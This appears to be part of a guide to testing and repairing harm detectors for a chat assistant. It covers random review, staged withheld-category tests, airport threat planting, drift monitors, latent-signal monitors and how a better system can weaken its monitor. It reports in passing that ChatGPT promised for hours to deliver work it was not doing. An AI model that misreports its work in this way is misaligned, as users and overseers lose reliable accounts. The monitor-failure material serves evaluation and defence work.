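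The same problem affects training. In a random sample of 100 phone scripts, about 30 would be harmful. If the company adds its 150 invented misses, 180 of 250 examples are harmful, and the detector learns a harm rate of 72% instead of 30%. The company can train on the invented cases but should set its threshold using randomly chosen exchanges.

An empty search is some evidence that a weakness does not exist, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose the company gives even odds that its detector has another weakness as large as the one for phone scripts. If its searchers would find such a weakness 80% of the time and they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to

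(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. The company rarely knows which figure applies, especially for a kind of harm its searchers have never considered.

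## Testing whether the repair worked

A month after the company adds random review and retrains its detector, daily flags have fallen from 2,000 to 500. Harmful use may have fallen, but the detector may also have become weaker, or users may have moved to forms of harm it does not recognise.

Of the original 2,000 flags, 1,400 were false alarms, and an unchanged detector would keep raising them on the same harmless traffic even if every harmful user left. A drop to 500 flags therefore means that the detector or the harmless traffic has changed, whether or not the amount of harm has. If reviewers find that 300 of the 500 flags are correct, precision has doubled from 30% to 60%, but all three explanations are still possible.

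| | Before | Harm fell | Detector weakened | Harm moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges a day | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 600 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Missed | 400 | 200 | 700 | 700 |
| Recall on current traffic | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Recall on a fixed set of older harmful exchanges | 60% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

In the last column, half of the harmful exchanges now take a form the detector never flags, and it still catches 60% of the rest.

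Random review can distinguish the first explanation, that harm has fallen, from the other two. If reviewers label 3,000 passed exchanges a day for 30 days, they will find about 18 misses if harm has fallen and about 63 if it has not. The company can then run the new detector on a fixed set of older harmful exchanges. If recall on that set has dropped, the detector is weaker. If recall has held steady while misses on current traffic have risen, the harm has probably moved, and the new misses should have topics or wording that the older set lacks. Nobody should have used the fixed set for training, and it must include misses from earlier random reviews, because the old detector would score 100% on a set containing only its own catches.

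### A staged test

To learn whether the repaired system would discover a new kind of harm, the company can stage one, using a category that its staff know well but its detector does not. The test has six steps:

1. Fix the success criterion before anyone sees a result. For example, reviewers must label at least ten exchanges from the new category within 14 days. The retrained detector must then flag 60% of the category, with no more than 1,400 false alarms a day overall.
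2. Draw an evaluation sample that the repair never touched. It should come from raw traffic, and the team should remove anything that closely resembles a training example.
3. Withhold a harm category from training. The company might choose advertisements for flats that do not exist, delete every example and paraphrase of them from the training data, and train a copy of the detector on the rest.
4. Release the category into the stream at a known rate, such as 50 exchanges a day.
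5. Record whether the review and retraining loop finds the category, how soon, and after how many misses.
6. Repeat the test with the remedy switched off.

The test need not put users at risk. The full detector can keep protecting live traffic while the weakened copy scores a recording of that traffic with the staged exchanges mixed in.

If the copy flags none of the false advertisements, the company will release 700 of them over 14 days. Reviewers who check a random 2% will find about 14, and they will have about a 90% chance of finding at least the required ten. If the criterion were ten labels within a week, the test would fail most of the time even if the remedy worked as designed, so the team should do this calculation before the test.

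The sixth step matters because a detector trained on other kinds of fraud may flag some of the false advertisements anyway. Reviewers would label these, and retraining on those labels might teach the detector to catch the others without any random review. If the company tests eight withheld categories and the loop finds seven with random review and five without it, only two of the seven are evidence that the remedy works.

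A withheld category is still easier than a new one in one respect, because the reviewers already have a written rule for false advertisements and will recognise any they come across by chance. They may not recognise a new harm that nobody has described.

### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports have used planted cases for years, because the officers who screen baggage almost never see a real bomb. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then records whether the officer reports it. Under European Union rules, many airports send officers with low scores for retraining.

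The score is only reliable if the planted threats are realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some images had technical faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged only 8% of the images unrealistic when the system put the threat in a bag or suitcase, compared with 65% when it put the threat among loose items in a tray.

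Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the planted threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. A real attacker would also try to hide a weapon better than a computer that places it at random. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the score probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. But they consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on planted images also do well on a separate certification test. The company could use planted exchanges to compare two versions of its detector, but should not report the result as the detector's recall.

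Tests with real objects have the same problem. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the office that audits US agencies for Congress, covers tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. The Transportation Security Administration ran one such programme with local role players. In 2015 it decided that its earlier results were unreliable and the pass rates probably too high. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests.

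The agency also adjusts its library of threat images, replacing those that nearly everyone catches and reassessing those that officers often miss. This keeps the test useful, but a change in the average score may then reflect the new images instead of a change in officers' performance. GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results from the image system in 2013. Software problems had kept the system switched off on some new machines, so an airport with no recorded misses might have run no tests.

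Planting cases can also change how people search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes, with a T present in one trial in ten. Adding 50 trials with a planted T, and telling the students afterwards where it was, helped them find more of the other Ts. When there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more often at items resembling the planted targets but did not inspect more items overall.

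Planted phone scripts may train the company's reviewers to notice phone scripts. A random sample of 3,000 passed exchanges contains about one real miss. Adding 30 planted ones makes harmful exchanges about 25 times as common in the sample, and reviewers may be more alert than usual. The company should vary the plants and have a second group of reviewers read some samples without plants.

A detector may respond to the style of planted harmful exchanges, as it can with synthetic training examples. The company could check for this by training a small classifier to tell planted harmful exchanges from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the detector could be using the same clues.

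### Ten withheld categories

Sandoval and Topcu's monitor raises an alarm when more verdicts than usual look doubtful. They ran most of the staged test with Llama Guard 3 as the classifier. They withheld ten categories of harm, including fraud, defamation and disinformation, from their probes' training data. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000, the chance that an item came from that run's withheld category rose steadily from zero to 30%.

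The monitor raised an alarm in all ten runs for each category. The new category's median share at the time of the alarm was 11.5%, and medians for individual categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. By the time the share reached 11.5%, about 420 items from the new category would have arrived, some of them harmless. On traffic with nothing added, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs.

These rates are far above those in the company's traffic, where all harm together makes up 0.1% and would reach only 1% even after a tenfold rise. A monitor calibrated on millions of exchanges could be more sensitive than one calibrated on 2,000, but the study does not test this. The company should release its withheld category at a rate it might face in practice.

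The researchers also compared their monitor with a simpler one that watches for changes in the classifier's scores. The simpler monitor detected the new category in all 100 runs too, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. The probes therefore gave a somewhat earlier warning but raised more false alarms. Their larger advantage is that they can correct individual verdicts, which the simpler monitor cannot do.

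In a separate set of 100 episodes, each alarm led to an audit. The researchers labelled 300 items, retrained the probes, and tested them on another 300. They accepted the new probes if recall had fallen by no more than five percentage points from its level before the new category arrived, and if the rate of wrongly blocked items had risen by no more than five points. If the probes failed, the researchers could add 300 labels at a time, up to 1,200.

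Recall rose in 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, compared with the old probes on the same items. The median change was a gain of 1.4 points. With only 300 test items, a single measurement of recall had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, although comparing old and new probes on the same items removes some of that noise.

A repair could pass without improving anything because the acceptance rule only requires performance to be close to the old standard, and a new category that does little damage barely changes performance. In the accepted episodes, the old probes already had a median recall of 79.2%. The researchers give the minimum recall needed to pass for one episode, 76.05%. If the minimums for the other episodes were similar, many would have passed without any repair. Running the same check on the old probes would show how many, so the staged test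 includes a run without the remedy.

The small test set could also make a repair look like a failure. In one episode, the probes kept failing even after the researchers had used all 3,720 available labels, so they retrained the classifier. One of the 300-item test sets contained only 47 harmful items, so each miss lowered recall by about two percentage points. The original classifier with updated probes failed on that set but passed on a larger one with 573 harmful items. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that retraining was necessary.

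Their monitor cannot detect a change that leaves its counts of doubtful verdicts the same. This can happen when the probes are as confident about the new harm as they are about ordinary traffic, or when the reference period already contains a lot of harm. After each successful repair in a series, the researchers added the new category to the reference traffic. When fraud arrived, four earlier categories made up 54% of that traffic, and the monitor raised no alarm. It had raised one in all ten runs where fraud arrived alone. The earlier harm had become part of what the software treated as normal, like the parked pickup in the aerial surveillance study.

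The study provides good evidence that such a loop can detect a large influx of unfamiliar harm, although the researchers controlled when each category arrived. It provides much weaker evidence that the loop's repairs then helped.

### When users are unhappy

A test based on the company's own categories covers only harms that its staff can think of. Users' reactions can reveal others. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. Without a list of failures to look for, language models find these conversations, assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and describe what went wrong. Further analysis then groups similar cases.

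Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked ChatGPT to write a spreadsheet program that would delete certain data. The program deleted entire rows, and the user lost everything. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user complained. In another, ChatGPT promised for hours to deliver work it was not doing.

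The signal is more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for counting failures. If the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they contain only 18% of all violations, so the signal misses the other 82%.

Some harmful conversations leave the user satisfied. OpenAI's search found a possible scam in which a user asked ChatGPT to improve a message begging someone for a gift card. But the search flagged it because the message described the user's distress, which the model treated as a sign that the user was upset. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The person who asked for the bail script would probably have shown no sign of being upset.

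OpenAI uses mood only to choose conversations for closer inspection and does not train ChatGPT to improve it. Training ChatGPT to improve mood could make mood a less reliable signal, just as training against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable.

### Signals from inside the model

Another possible check is a monitor that reads the model's internal signals, which might catch requests that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway. In October 2026, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested 38 versions of such monitors on 15 open models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*.

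The researchers treated each model's refusals as a detector. The test set had 2,248 requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked alarming. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and about 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless requests as the model had refused. Without this step, a monitor could look better just by flagging more requests.

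| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| Simple classifier that reads only the text | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard compares the model's internal signals for a request with its average signals for known harmful and harmless requests. It worked best just before the reply, when the model has largely settled whether to refuse. To find out what it was measuring there, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. Scores that depended only on the request should be similar in both models. Scores taken at the end of the request mostly were, but those taken just before the reply followed each model's own decision.

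Every monitor that clearly beat the refusals was tied to the model's decision in this way. Such a monitor can catch requests that the model nearly refused, but not those it was far from refusing. Some of the gain was also an artefact of counting refusals by searching for standard phrases. In a check of 135 harmful requests counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Many of the others were refusals in different words, or partial or softened answers.

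The study tested fairly simple monitors on models with up to 32 billion parameters and set each threshold using about 24 harmless requests. The more elaborate probes that companies use might do better, but the company can apply the same comparison to them. If a monitor catches no more harm than the assistant's refusals at the same false-alarm rate, it may add little protection. If a monitor catches more, the company should check whether the assistant would have answered the additional requests it caught.

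Combining all seven of Karne's monitors under a shared false-alarm rate of 1% did not help either. Together they let through 184 of the 344 softened requests, more than the best monitor did alone.

### When a better system weakens its monitor

A monitor's recall also depends on the system it monitors. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a neural network to drive a simulated car through a city. A separate monitor, which did not use machine learning, measured the distance to obstacles with a laser sensor and braked in an emergency. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips. They recorded each crash, then replayed the trip to see whether the monitor would have prevented it.

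| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic: crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary traffic: share the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Ordinary traffic: crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles: crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice the vehicles: share the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Twice the vehicles: crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

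The fifth version drove better, but with the monitor on it crashed more often in all four traffic conditions the researchers tested. Further training had removed many of the mistakes the monitor could correct, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes were ones it could not correct. The monitor had not changed. An engineer who assumed it would still prevent the same share of crashes would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

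Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was immature and crashed far more often than any real one, and that their finding shows only that the effect can happen. The monitor's braking also could not cause accidents in their setup. But the finding is enough to rule out testing the two parts separately and multiplying the results.

A chat assistant could produce the same effect. In the earlier example, the company's assistant answered 300 harmful requests a day and the detector flagged 60 of them. Suppose an update teaches the assistant to refuse 50 of those 60, perhaps because they are bluntly worded. The detector now flags 10 of the remaining 250, so its recall has fallen from 20% to 4%. Yet it still misses 240 a day, and the assistant gives fewer harmful answers. The company should report the number of misses alongside recall, and measure both again whenever it changes the assistant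 or the detector.

### A checklist for an outside assessor

An assessor who has only a few days with the company could ask for:

- The success criterion, with proof that the team wrote it before seeing any results.
- The estimated number of misses before and after the repair, from random review, with margins of error.
- A record of how the team chose the evaluation sample and kept it out of training.
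- The results for every withheld category, including the failures: the rate of release, the days and misses before discovery, and recall after retraining.
- The same results with the remedy switched off.
- A mixture of planted and real harmful exchanges without labels, to see whether the assessor can tell them apart.
- Recall on the requests that the current assistant answers, at a stated false-alarm rate.
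- A list of changes to the assistant and the detector since the last test.

The assessor should also choose one withheld category personally and tell the reviewers nothing about it until the test is over.
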